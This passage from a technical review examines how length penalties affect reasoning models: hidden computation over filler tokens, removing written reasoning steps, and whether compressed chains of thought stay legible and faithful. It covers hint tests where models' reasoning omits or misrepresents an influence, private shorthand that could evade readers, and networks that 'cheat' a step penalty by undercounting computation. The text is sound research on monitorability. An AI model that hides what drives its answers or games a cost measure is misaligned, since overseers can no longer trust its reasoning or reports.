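*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on filler. The researchers studied two very large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had undergone reinforcement learning for written reasoning. Each prompt contained a question, then filler, then a cue to answer. All four kinds of task had intermediate results that the researchers could name in advance.

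| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | — |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a retrieved name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, find 3da − 79 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

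The equations matter most for the question of displaced reasoning because the model can't recall the intermediate values. In the example, it starts from 51 and has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Dots, numbers in order and letters in order helped about equally. On the one-fact task, accuracy was about ten points lower with scrambled sequences than with ordered ones. Filler before the question gave no benefit, as expected if computation at the filler positions has to use the question. Very long filler reduced the gains. Qwen 3 480B, another model of comparable scale, improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

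Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, also benefited from filler when its written reasoning was suppressed. When asked to produce the filler itself, it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 39.2%. That is a gain of 0.0042 per token, about 20 times the highest penalty that Ehab and colleagues used for their stopping rules. A total-length penalty of ordinary size would therefore reduce the benefit of the dots without eliminating it. However, written steps would incur the same penalty per token and would probably help more.

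Brauer and colleagues examined the filler positions with the logit lens, a method that translates activations partway through the network into the tokens they most resemble. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

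A readable value might still play no part in producing the answer. To test this, Brauer and colleagues used 500 pairs of one-fact questions with the same number to add but different facts. A transformer stores each token's activations and uses them when processing later tokens. In each pair, the researchers copied the stored activations for the filler positions from one question, the donor, into the other, the target, and left everything else unchanged. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

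The result also held for a value the model had computed. On 409 pairs of equation problems, the donor's answer rose in rank from 236th to 15th. The transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4%. The filler positions clearly influence the answer but don't determine it alone, since the model can still use the original question. In the two-fact task, the influence was concentrated at the positions where the facts had been visible through the lens. Replacing the 12 positions that most often showed the first fact had 93% of the effect of replacing the whole filler region, while replacing the other 41 had little effect.

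Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They applied the lens to the second half of the layers at every filler position, removed tokens common to all examples, and ranked the rest by total strength. The right values ranked in the top two in 35% to 85% of examples, depending on the task and model. When a separate language model read the top 50 tokens, the right values were among its first two guesses in 82% to 94% of examples.

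These rates cover only questions that the model answered correctly, and the higher range depends partly on context in the list. For DeepSeek V3 on the two-fact task, removing all non-numeric tokens, such as fragments of the elements' names, cut recovery of both facts from 82.3% to 36.4%. On the equations, which offer no such context, the procedure found the key intermediate value about 82% of the time with or without the second model's help. In all the tasks, the intermediate results fit in a word or a number, and no model had been trained to conceal them. The method can't detect computation in the attention patterns, or in activations that don't correspond to any token.

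When the model solved the equations without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and later values in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values followed the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Computation with filler therefore looked more like an ordinary single pass spread across the dots than like the written steps done silently. This comparison was visual and covered only one task, but it fits the theory, under which filler can add width but not depth.

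### Training away the written steps

None of these experiments trained a model with a length penalty. The results show that a model can compute over meaningless tokens, but not whether a penalty would cause it to do so instead of writing out its steps. Computation would have shifted from the written steps to the hidden state only if training reduced those steps while the model did more of the same work in its activations.

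Training can move computation from written steps into hidden state when it is designed to. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained models to write out their steps, then removed the steps a few tokens at a time from the beginning, continuing to train after each removal. By the end, the models answered without writing any steps. GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with 99% accuracy, a task whose written steps would have taken 246 tokens. The same model trained only on questions and answers reached 29% on four-digit numbers and failed completely on nine-digit ones.

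The internalised version ran 11 times as fast as the one that wrote its steps. Multiplication suits the method because it belongs to TC⁰ and many of its parts can be computed in parallel. Results on the GSM8K word problems were more modest.

| Model | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
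| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

For Mistral 7B, gradually removing the written steps recovered 13 of the 30 points that separated direct answers from answers with written steps. For Phi-3, it recovered 3 of 46.

The process was fragile. The model failed to learn seven-digit multiplication when 16 tokens were removed per pass through the training data instead of eight. Even at eight tokens per pass, one run on nine-digit multiplication succeeded and another failed, though they differed only in their random seed. Removing steps from the end also worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the model has to fit late steps, which depend on earlier ones, into the few positions left before the answer, but can spread early steps across the whole question.

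*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a version that replaces the removed steps with padding. The task is to decide whether the number of ones in part of a string is odd or even, which can be divided into a tree of smaller problems. Training removes the written steps one level of the tree at a time, and the model can do the missing computation at the padding positions. Because blank tokens replace the legible ones, the total length stays the same.

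Gradually removing the written steps works less well for longer and more varied reasoning. *When Internalization Fails* (2026) reports that it gave little benefit on competition mathematics. Models trained on reasoning that was cut off after a fixed number of tokens wrote more text after the reasoning section, which undermined the savings. The computation appears to have moved into this later text, as in the hybrid models, rather than into hidden state.

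A length penalty provides weaker guidance than any of these methods. Deng and colleagues train the model on the correct answer at every stage, so it learns even from questions it gets wrong. Under reinforcement learning, an attempt that leaves out a written step earns the reward for correctness only if the answer is still right. A model can therefore learn to do a step without writing it out only if such attempts already succeed sometimes. A slowly rising penalty might imitate the gradual removal of steps, while a sudden large one would resemble the faster schedule that failed.

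### Direct answers before and after a length penalty

The clearest test would train one copy of a model with a length penalty and another for correctness alone, then measure how much each improved at answering correctly with no written steps. If the penalised copy improved more, the penalty would have strengthened its hidden computation. This comparison seems not to have been published. The nearest experiments measure accuracy with shortened reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether the remaining text is faithful.

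In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), GRPO training with a penalty of 0.005 per token shortened a one-billion-parameter Llama model's GSM8K responses from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 in 50 steps. Accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The penalty covered the whole response, so the only unpenalized computation was inside the forward passes the model still ran, and the model evidently didn't do enough of it to replace the steps it stopped writing. Average reward still rose, from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the reduction in the penalty outweighed the lost accuracy. With a penalty this large, reward could rise without hidden computation replacing the written steps, and 50 training steps left the model little time to learn that replacement.

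In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model could still answer GSM8K questions correctly after a length penalty had cut its reasoning by 90%. The paper attributes this to the problems being easy, so that most of the reasoning was unnecessary. A 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its reasoning much less. That fits the paper's explanation, since the problems are harder for a smaller model, but the larger model may also have done more of the reasoning in its hidden state, since it can compute more in each pass. Knowing how often the original model was right without writing anything would help to separate the two explanations.

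Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive measurements in *Budget Internalization*. They trained three models with a fixed cap on response length and gave no reward to an attempt that reached the cap without an answer. This works like a penalty that is zero up to the cap and the whole reward beyond it. One model, Qwen3.5-4B, was trained with a cap of about 4,000 tokens and then scored 34.8 percentage points higher than the original model on AIME problems at the same limit.

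Part of that gain came from finishing in time, since the original model was usually still reasoning at the limit. Zavidnyi and colleagues estimated this part by cutting off the original model's reasoning and making it answer, which raised its score by only 8.9 points. They infer that training had compressed the reasoning itself. The trained model may have wasted fewer words, moved steps into hidden state, or both, and accuracy at a limit of 4,000 tokens can't distinguish these possibilities.

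With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the order reversed, and the trained model scored 30.2 points lower than the original. It used about 5,000 tokens on average, while the original used 27,000. Making it continue past its first answer did not raise its AIME score at that limit. If hidden computation had fully replaced the missing written work, the trained model would have kept up with the original, so on these problems, at least, a good part of that work was not replaced.

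## What length penalties do to the readability and faithfulness of reasoning

A length penalty that cuts a model's reasoning to a fraction of its former size may leave out information that people need. Developers and safety researchers read a model's chain of thought to see how it reached an answer and to look for signs of misbehaviour. A penalty could make the text less legible, meaning harder for a reader to follow, and less faithful, meaning less likely to include what drove the answer. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties first among the reasons to expect reasoning to become harder to monitor. Experiments so far only partly support that prediction.

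### Why a charge per token favours dense text

A penalty on every token rewards a model for packing more information into each one. The break-even penalty depends only on token count and accuracy, not on whether a reader understands the text. The shorter text may therefore be harder to follow, depending on what the model leaves out.

A model trained with a length penalty often leaves out words that nobody needed. Arora and Zanette asked a seven-billion-parameter model for the sum of 1 and 1. Before training, it wrote more than a page, with digressions on apples, binary numbers, Roman numerals and Euclid. After training at their strongest penalty, it identified the two numbers, added them and gave the result in three plain sentences, which are easier to check than the longer answer.

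Abbreviations can shorten reasoning and keep it readable if they are defined, but a length penalty also rewards leaving out the definitions. Suppose a phrase takes five tokens, its abbreviation takes one, and defining the abbreviation takes eight. Over ten uses, the abbreviation saves 32 tokens with a definition and 40 without one. A human reader needs the definition, but the model may not if training has given the abbreviation a stable meaning. Such private shorthand could make reasoning unreadable while the reasoning still works.

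Harmless savings probably come first, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes sometimes, and terse arithmetic is common in ordinary text. A private shorthand is rare at the start and probably lowers accuracy until the model has learned to use it. Many training runs also include a KL term, which penalizes the model for moving its token probabilities away from those of the original model. Arora and Zanette used a small KL coefficient of 0.001. The term slightly discourages unusual language, so their results may not carry over to training without it.

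### Attempts to produce unreadable reasoning

In autumn 2025, researchers tried to create a model whose reasoning was unreadable but useful, so that they could study it. They used GRPO on mathematics problems to further train two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. A separate language model rated the readability of the reasoning from 0 to 100, based on grammar, word choice, ease of understanding and use of languages other than English.

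For the length experiments, the group used the model with seven billion parameters. Each prompt stated a target length, and the basic reward was

reward = correct − 0.002 × |target length − actual length|

so the model lost reward for writing too little as well as too much. In one run, some problems had a target of 10 tokens and others a target of 500. After 8,000 training examples, the model wrote about 270 tokens for the 10-token target and got 86.5% of those problems right, compared with 88.8% at the 500-token target. With the longer target, it sometimes made up a second problem to fill the space.

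The group then set a target of 50 tokens for every problem and trained on about 30,000 examples. The model learned to write exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful work in them. The size of the penalty explains much of this. A correct answer of 550 tokens earned 1 − 0.002 × 500 = 0, the same as a wrong answer of exactly 50 tokens.

A gentler version removed the penalty for responses within 50 tokens of the target and gradually lowered the target from 300–500 tokens to 0–200. Responses shrank to about 180 tokens, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. A reader could generally follow the reasoning, though it was not always coherent. Across all the length experiments, the group found no good example of reasoning that was both illegible and functional.

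Two other kinds of pressure did produce strange text, and neither involved a length penalty. The first was a high sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. At a temperature of 1.5, and with a small bonus for varied output, models began to insert irrelevant words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" into their solutions, while accuracy on grade-school problems held steady or rose. Several of the words recurred in runs with different random seeds. The steps between these words remained readable, so the models had apparently learned to ignore them. Without the bonus, or at a temperature of 1.3, models did little or none of this on the same problems.

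The second was a KL term with its sign reversed, which rewarded the model for differing from the original model. Models often solved the problem in clear language and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks, which earned the reward without putting the answer at risk. At a low sampling temperature of 0.3, their reasoning often stayed fully readable despite the reward.

| Training pressure | Charge on length? | What happened to the text | What happened to accuracy |
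|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature with a bonus for variety | No | Irrelevant words scattered through readable steps | Held or rose |
| Reward for differing from the original model | No | Readable solution followed by repeated characters | Often held |
| Targets of 10 and 500 tokens, mixed | Yes | About 270 tokens at the shorter target, some padding at the longer | 86.5% and 88.8% |
| Target lowered gradually | Yes | About 180 tokens, generally readable | Fell from 80% to 47% |
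| Target of 50 tokens throughout | Yes | Exactly 50 tokens, with little useful reasoning | Fell |

These results are somewhat reassuring, but the models were small and the penalties were severe. With a penalty of 0.002 per token, the model lost accuracy before it developed any shorthand. A larger model trained for much longer under a milder penalty would have more opportunity to develop shorthand, but the group did not test that.

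Pressure to write more can also damage the text. In an informal experiment on forecasting questions, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model began to shorten its reasoning during training, so the experimenter penalized it for straying from a target length. With a target of 600 tokens and a leeway of 400 in either direction, the text stayed normal. With a target of 1,000 tokens and a leeway of 200, the model wrote garbled sentences. With a target of about 1,600 tokens, its average length before training, it wrote gibberish. The experimenter deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with the other model making up a second problem as padding.

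Illegible reasoning also occurs in much larger models. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 models. Three of them (R1, R1-Zero and QwQ) often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave a coherent final response. Claude models wrote more legibly. Larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained the same way, and harder questions produced less legible reasoning.

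The unreadable parts of the reasoning may have helped these models reach correct answers. When Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and had the models continue from there, accuracy fell by 53%. However, continuing from an edited transcript is unfamiliar to a model, and this alone could lower its accuracy. A cleaner test would train one copy of the original model on the unedited transcripts and another on transcripts with the gibberish removed, then compare the two.

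Jose's survey compared different models, not different strengths of length penalty, so it gives no reason to attribute the illegibility to such a penalty. Jose considers whether the illegibility comes from hidden messages, tokens that no longer serve a purpose, or accidents of training. Among the experiments described here, the controlled length penalties produced shorter text, padding and lower accuracy, while the stray words and repeated characters appeared without any length penalty.

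### The hint test

Readable reasoning can still misrepresent how a model reached its answer. To detect this, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer, so they add an influence themselves. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then pick one of the other options at random and ask again, adding a hint that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether this influence is stated in its reasoning.

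faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning admits the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option

For example, if a model switches to the hinted option on 200 of 1,000 questions and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 80 of those 200, its faithfulness rate is 40%. The rate excludes the other 800 questions.

This makes the rate sensitive to which answers switch. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a model asked the same question twice may change its answer, sometimes to the hinted option by chance. In those cases, reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is faithful, but the test counts it as unfaithful. A training method that made answers more consistent would reduce these chance switches and could raise the measured rate without making the reasoning more faithful.

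How often models are found to admit using a hint also depends on the type of hint and on what counts as an admission. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports admission rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 models. Rates were lowest for hints that appealed to social pressure, such as a user's stated opinion, and highest for hints that involved breaking rules. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, whereas Chen and colleagues had earlier reported 39%. *Lie to Me* attributes the gap to differences in the hints, the model version and the criteria for an admission.

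How often researchers find an acknowledgement of the hint depends even more on where they look. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found one in about 87.5% of thinking sections but only about 28.6% of final answers. A length penalty shortens the thinking section, where most of these acknowledgements appear.

### Two studies with opposite trends

In a later version of their paper, Arora and Zanette gave the hint test to models trained with their length penalty, which applies only to correct answers. They searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor" and found that faithfulness fell as the penalty grew stronger.

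In early 2026, two researchers revisited the question in a project of about two weeks and found that faithfulness rose. They trained two models from different families, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, with Arora and Zanette's reward formula and kept the small KL term from the earlier work. The training data was 2,400 mathematics problems from the earlier paper's collection, with eight attempts at each.

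The main runs lasted 100 steps, at penalty strengths (α) of up to 0.4. The most compressed version of Qwen3-4B trained for another 60 steps at 0.6. Its output fell to about 15% of the original length, and the researchers struggled to shorten it further without damaging the model's abilities. They checked that accuracy held up on AIME 2025, but the model attempted each of the 30 problems only once, so the check could easily miss a drop of several percentage points.

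They then ran the hint test with several kinds of hint on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Another language model, GPT-5.1-mini, judged the reasoning in place of a keyword search. It counted an answer as faithful only if the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for choosing that answer.

By this measure, faithfulness rose in both models, and it rose further with stronger penalties and longer training. It increased roughly linearly with the reduction in reasoning length. The researchers measured length on mathematics problems and faithfulness on MMLU, so models that had learned to shorten their mathematical reasoning more also tended to reason more openly about unrelated questions.

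The two researchers also tested the models that Arora and Zanette had trained. When they used the judge, faithfulness again rose with the penalty. With the keyword search, they reproduced the earlier figures to within the 95% confidence interval for all but one model. Because the same models gave both trends, differences in training can't explain the disagreement.

The researchers had to experiment with the position of the hint to reproduce the earlier figures. Faithfulness rates were quite different depending on whether the hint was at the start, middle or end of the prompt. In their own tests, they mainly put it in the middle of the question, because this was more common in earlier work and made the models switch answers most often. Moving the hint can therefore look like a change in faithfulness, so a comparison between models is only informative if the hint is in the same place for all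 of them.

### What the two measures count

A keyword search and a judge classify reasoning differently when it mentions the hint but claims not to rely on it. For example, a model might write that the professor favours option A, say it must think for itself, and then choose A. The search counts this as faithful because the word "professor" appears, while the judge counts it as unfaithful because the reasoning denies the hint's influence.

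| What the reasoning does | Keyword search | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Never refers to the hint | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| Mentions the hint and claims to set it aside | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Mentions the hint and relies on it | Faithful | Faithful |
| Relies on the hint but describes it in other words | Unfaithful | Faithful |

A length penalty gives a model an incentive to stop mentioning a hint that it then claims to disregard, since the mention uses tokens and adds nothing to the stated argument. If such mentions disappear while the model openly relies on the hint more often, the two measures move in opposite directions.

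As a made-up example, suppose that a model switches to the hinted option on 100 questions. Its reasoning openly relies on the hint in 30 of them, mentions the hint but sets it aside in 40, and never refers to it in 30. The keyword search counts the first two groups, giving a rate of 70%, while the judge counts only the first, giving 30%. After training with a penalty, the three counts are 40, 10 and 50, so the keyword rate falls to 50% while the judge's rate rises to 40%.

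In this example, the number of answers that never mention the hint has also grown, from 30 to 50. The judge's score can therefore rise even when more answers omit the hint completely. A complete omission is the worst outcome for someone watching for hidden influences, because even an insincere remark about the professor helps them see where to look. The keyword search detects the increase in omissions, but it misses references in other words and can't distinguish an honest account from a misleading one.

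The judge comes closer to the intended meaning of faithfulness, because it classifies the role the reasoning gives to the hint. Zaman and Srivastava also chose a judge over a keyword search, because reasoning can mention a hint without being affected by it. However, a judge is a language model and can misread the text, especially when the reasoning goes back and forth. Reporting all the categories separately would be more informative than reporting either rate. Zaman and Srivastava have published whether the reasoning mentioned the hint and whether it relied on it for every switched answer from their own models, so others can make that comparison.

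### How much shorter text explains

The penalty may have raised the judge's score only by making responses shorter. If the original model was more open in its short responses, training it to write more short responses would raise the average score, even if its behaviour at any given length stayed the same.

The two researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B. They sorted the switched answers by length and calculated the faithfulness rate in each group. They then combined the trained model's mix of lengths with the original model's rates:

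expected rate = sum over length groups of (trained model's share of answers in the group × original model's faithfulness in the group)

The result is what the rate would be if training had changed only how often the model wrote responses of each length. For the model with the strongest penalty, the change in length explained about 41% of the rise in faithfulness and left about 59% unexplained.

Responses of the same length were also more faithful after training with a stronger penalty. The calculation therefore shows that the trained model was not only sampling from the original model's shorter responses. It does not prove that the shift in length caused the other 41%, because something else that changed along with length may have been the cause.

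In all versions of the model, faithfulness peaked in the same range of response lengths, so it is risky to extrapolate the linear relationship between compression and faithfulness. A penalty that pushed most responses below that range might start to reduce faithfulness, and a response with no reasoning can't contain any admission.

The researchers couldn't find the cause of the unexplained part. They looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to faithfulness. Adding the one they found pushed the model toward faithful reasoning, but subtracting it didn't have the opposite effect. They suspected that this direction tracked the habit of naming hints more than faithfulness itself.

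The researchers also measured backtracking by how often the model wrote "wait". Among responses of similar length, those with more backtracking tended to be more faithful. Training with the penalty reduced backtracking per token on the mathematics problems, which should have made responses less faithful. Yet among the shorter responses to hinted MMLU questions, the penalized model backtracked more than the original. After reading a few of these responses, the researchers speculate that when the model's own answer conflicts with the hinted one, it alternates between them until it cites the hint to break the tie.

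### Leaving something out and misleading the reader

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating an unmentioned hint as proof that a chain of thought is unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across a large network, so some of it will be lost when it is turned into a linear chain of thought. They call this incompleteness, and argue that an incomplete account can still be accurate about what it includes.

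Zaman and Srivastava conclude that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness in the hint test. They compared the test with other measures of faithfulness and found that, in some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning was faithful by those measures. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when they had larger computing budgets for answering, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

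The third kind of evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step, here the written reasoning, from the part that bypasses it. Some of the hint's influence on the answer could pass through the reasoning even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint. For example, the reasoning might dwell on arguments for the hinted option.

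That last finding can also support the opposite conclusion. Many people would call it rationalisation when reasoning argues for the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses similar vocabulary but counts answering from an unmentioned hint as a kind of unfaithfulness, which it calls a "completeness violation".

The disagreement is partly about what readers want to learn from the reasoning. An incomplete account can be enough to tell whether the written steps helped to produce the answer, but not for a safety researcher checking whether something improper influenced the model, because the omitted influence may be the only one that matters. The hint test is better suited to the safety researcher's question, and a low score on it does not show that the written steps played no part in producing the answer.

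If tight budgets suppress mentions of the hint, a length penalty should too, and Arora and Zanette's keyword search found that it did. But this argument does not predict the rise in open reliance that the judge found. A budget set at the time of answering may also work differently from a penalty in training, because only the penalty changes the model's habits.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* also suggests an addition to the test. In one experiment, arithmetic questions came with a hint that was right 75% of the time. The paper records how often the reasoning contains the hinted value and, separately, how often the model follows a wrong hint. The second figure measures the hint's influence without relying on what the model writes about it. With both figures for a penalized model, researchers could tell whether it had become more open about hints or only less susceptible to them.

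### Other behaviour after compression

Compression could also make a model less trustworthy in ways the hint test doesn't detect. The two researchers who trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B looked for several of these.

After a model had switched to the hinted option, the researchers began by showing it its own reasoning and asking whether the hint had been a significant input. They also asked it to confirm that it had not relied on the hint, to avoid rewarding a model's tendency to agree with whatever it is asked. A model scored 1 for admitting the hint's influence both times, 0.5 for admitting it once and 0 otherwise.

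When the reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalized model admitted the hint's influence more often than the original model did. This might have been because its reasoning was more explicit, so the researchers also showed it the original model's reasoning. It still admitted the influence more often than the original did when reading the same text. But there the penalized model was interpreting another model's transcript, so its readiness to admit the influence may not reflect any knowledge of its own reasoning.

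After training with a length penalty, all three models tested also gave more short, flat refusals and fewer refusals with an explanation on 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. The increase in short refusals was about 7 standard errors for DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model, 3.5 for Qwen3-4B and 2.4 for Nemotron-Nano-8B, so the evidence is weakest for Nemotron. The share of requests that the models complied with barely changed, and not in a consistent direction. The training problems were all mathematics, so the brevity had spread to a different kind of task. It also appeared in a few tasks where the penalized model took shortcuts.

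They found little difference in ordinary conversation. They compared Qwen3-4B after 100 training steps with the penalty and after 100 steps without it, using 100 requests from WildBench, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A judge found similar levels of confident falsehoods, confusion, rudeness, and too much or too little information. A sample of 100 requests is too small to detect modest changes. The judge also saw only the final answers, so it could not detect any decline in the reasoning behind them.

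## Learned halting and learned choice of thinking mode

A model trained with a length penalty stops reasoning by writing the marker that ends its reasoning. Other agents have a separate output used only to decide whether to keep computing. A penalty acts on that output directly, so we can calculate how strongly it pushes the agent to stop and whether stopping was worth it.

### Adaptive computation time

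Adaptive computation time, the method for which Graves devised the ponder cost, lets a recurrent network repeat its computation on one input before giving an output:

1. The network runs one step, which updates its hidden state and produces a provisional output.
2. A halting unit reads the hidden state and produces a halting score between 0 and 1.
3. The network adds this score to the scores from earlier steps. If the total is below 0.99, it runs another step.
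4. Once the total reaches 0.99, the network stops and averages its provisional outputs, using the halting scores as weights. The last output gets the remainder instead, which is 1 minus the sum of the earlier scores, so the weights add up to 1.

With N steps and a remainder R,

ponder cost = N + R

training loss = task error + τ × ponder cost

where τ is the price of a step. Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016), in *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*, give an example in which the first three scores sum to 0.4 and the fourth takes the total past 1. The network takes four steps, the remainder is 0.6 and the ponder cost is 4.6.

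The ponder cost includes R because N is a whole number. A slight change in a score usually leaves N the same, so a training method that works by small adjustments cannot use N. Raising any score before the last by 0.01 lowers R by 0.01, so the penalty pushes all of these scores up with the same strength, τ. Higher early scores eventually make the network stop a step sooner. The task error pushes them down when later outputs are better than earlier ones.

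The ponder cost jumps whenever N changes. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov, 2017) gives an example in which the second, third and fourth scores are fixed at one third and the first varies. If the first score is just under 0.323, the network needs a fourth step and the cost is about 4.01. If it is just over 0.323, the network stops after three steps, the remainder becomes 0.34 and the cost is 3.34. Graves's training rule treats N as fixed and only lowers R, so it does not account for the drop of 0.67 from removing a whole step. Graves first described the cost as smooth, and thanks several people for pointing out the error. The jumps may matter little in practice, since Figurnov and colleagues also ignored them and found that training still worked.

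### When the network stops thinking

Without a penalty, according to Graves, a network tends to compute for as long as it can, because this delays a prediction that may be wrong. With a high penalty, it may stop after a single step. In one of his tasks, each input contained up to 10 logical operations. An ordinary network got about 20% of the sequences wrong. With adaptive computation time and the penalty weight τ at 0.01 or below, the errors almost vanished. At higher values of τ, the number of steps fell to one, and the network behaved exactly like the ordinary one.

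A high penalty can make guessing after one step the best policy, but networks also fail at penalties too low to justify it. Another of Graves's tasks was to decide whether a list of up to 64 items contained an odd or even number of ones. The mean error was below 5% for penalty weights (τ) up to 0.03, and higher penalties gave less accurate solutions. Guessing on this task gives a task loss of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and a later method solved it with the same kind of network in about three steps. Going from one step to three adds at most 2 to the ponder cost, so guessing is the better policy only if τ is above about 0.35. Between 0.03 and 0.35, training evidently missed solutions that would have scored better on the objective. A likely reason is that the penalty applies from the first update, before the network has learned to make use of a second step.

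*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021), which presents the later method, also retested adaptive computation time on the odd-or-even task, with τ at zero and at 19 values between 0.0002 and 0.02. Only a few of these values solved the task, and the results varied widely between random seeds, yet Graves had reported a mean error below 5% across this whole range. The two studies used different learning rates and caps on the number of steps, so the outcome seems to depend on much more than τ.

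### Ten steps for the price of one

Graves reports in a footnote that he also tried penalizing the expected number of steps, and that the networks learned to "cheat". In this version, each halting score is the chance of stopping at that step if the network has not already stopped, and the penalty is the average number of steps that these chances imply.

Suppose the first score is 0.98, the next eight are 0 and the tenth is 1. The network runs ten steps, but the penalty counts only

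0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18 steps

The tenth output can dominate the final average despite its weight of only 0.02 if the network makes it 1,000 times as large as the first. The measured computation is 1.18 steps, although the network runs 10. Penalizing N, the number of steps run, prevents this undercount, because the penalty for ten steps is then at least 10.

### The disuse loop

Figurnov and colleagues applied adaptive computation time to a residual network, an image classifier built from units that each add a correction to their input. Their network, ResNet-101, has four blocks of 3, 4, 23 and 3 units. Each block has its own halting scores and can skip its last units.

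In Figurnov and colleagues' residual network, each unit has its own weights. If a block tends to halt early, its last units contribute little to the output and receive little training. They stay useless, so skipping them lowers the ponder cost by more than using them would lower the task error, and the network keeps skipping them. Figurnov and colleagues call these "dead residual units" and observed that they recover very slowly. Graves's recurrent network doesn't have this problem because all its steps share the same weights, so training an early step also trains the later ones. The collapse to one step on his logic task must therefore have a different cause.

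Figurnov and colleagues used two remedies. They gave the halting units an initial bias of −3, which makes each score about 0.047, so a block would run about 21 units before halting. This kept nearly all the units in use early in training. They also started from a fully trained ResNet-101, whose last units were already useful. Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov used both again in their 2017 paper, with a different halting method.

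The table shows results when the network halts for the whole image at once. For comparison, each fixed network always uses about as many units as the adaptive one uses on average.

| τ | Units used in the 23-unit block | Accuracy, adaptive | Accuracy, fixed depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 17.9 | 75.37% | 75.88% |
| 0.001 | 13.7 | 75.05% | 75.69% |
| 0.005 | 5.9 | 73.95% | 74.34% |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 73.11% | 73.03% |

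The full network scored 76.01%. With the remedies in place, the large block stayed in use at low penalties but shrank to about three units at τ = 0.01. At that penalty, the network skips about 21 of its 33 units, which lowers the training loss by about 0.21. The accuracies don't show whether the skipped units could have reduced the task error by more than that, so either the penalty or the disuse loop could have caused the shrinkage.

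The learned halting also brought no benefit here, since a simpler fixed-depth network did slightly better at three of the four penalties. A version that halts separately at each position in the image roughly matched the fixed networks at the training resolution and beat them on larger images.

### PonderNet

In PonderNet, the halting output at step n gives the chance hₙ of stopping at that step if the network is still running. The probability of stopping at exactly step n is therefore

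pₙ = hₙ × (1 − h₁) × … × (1 − hₙ₋₁)

When in use, the network stops at random according to these chances and gives the output of the step where it stopped. It doesn't average outputs, so an oversized late output gains nothing. The training loss is

loss = sum over n of (pₙ × error at step n) + β × KL(p, g)

The KL term measures how far the network's stopping distribution p is from a prior g that the designer chooses. Under g, the chance of stopping is a at every step, so the average number of steps is 1/a.

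Banino and colleagues argue that simply minimizing the number of steps is not necessarily a good objective. Expanding the KL term shows what they changed. Leaving aside the cap on the number of steps,

KL = c × (average number of steps) − (entropy of p) + constant

where c = −ln(1 − a). The first part is an ordinary charge per step. The entropy is high when many different stopping points have a reasonable probability, so the second part rewards the network for keeping them all in play. Later steps then keep receiving some training. The probabilistic method of Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov also uses a prior of this shape, but has only the charge per step.

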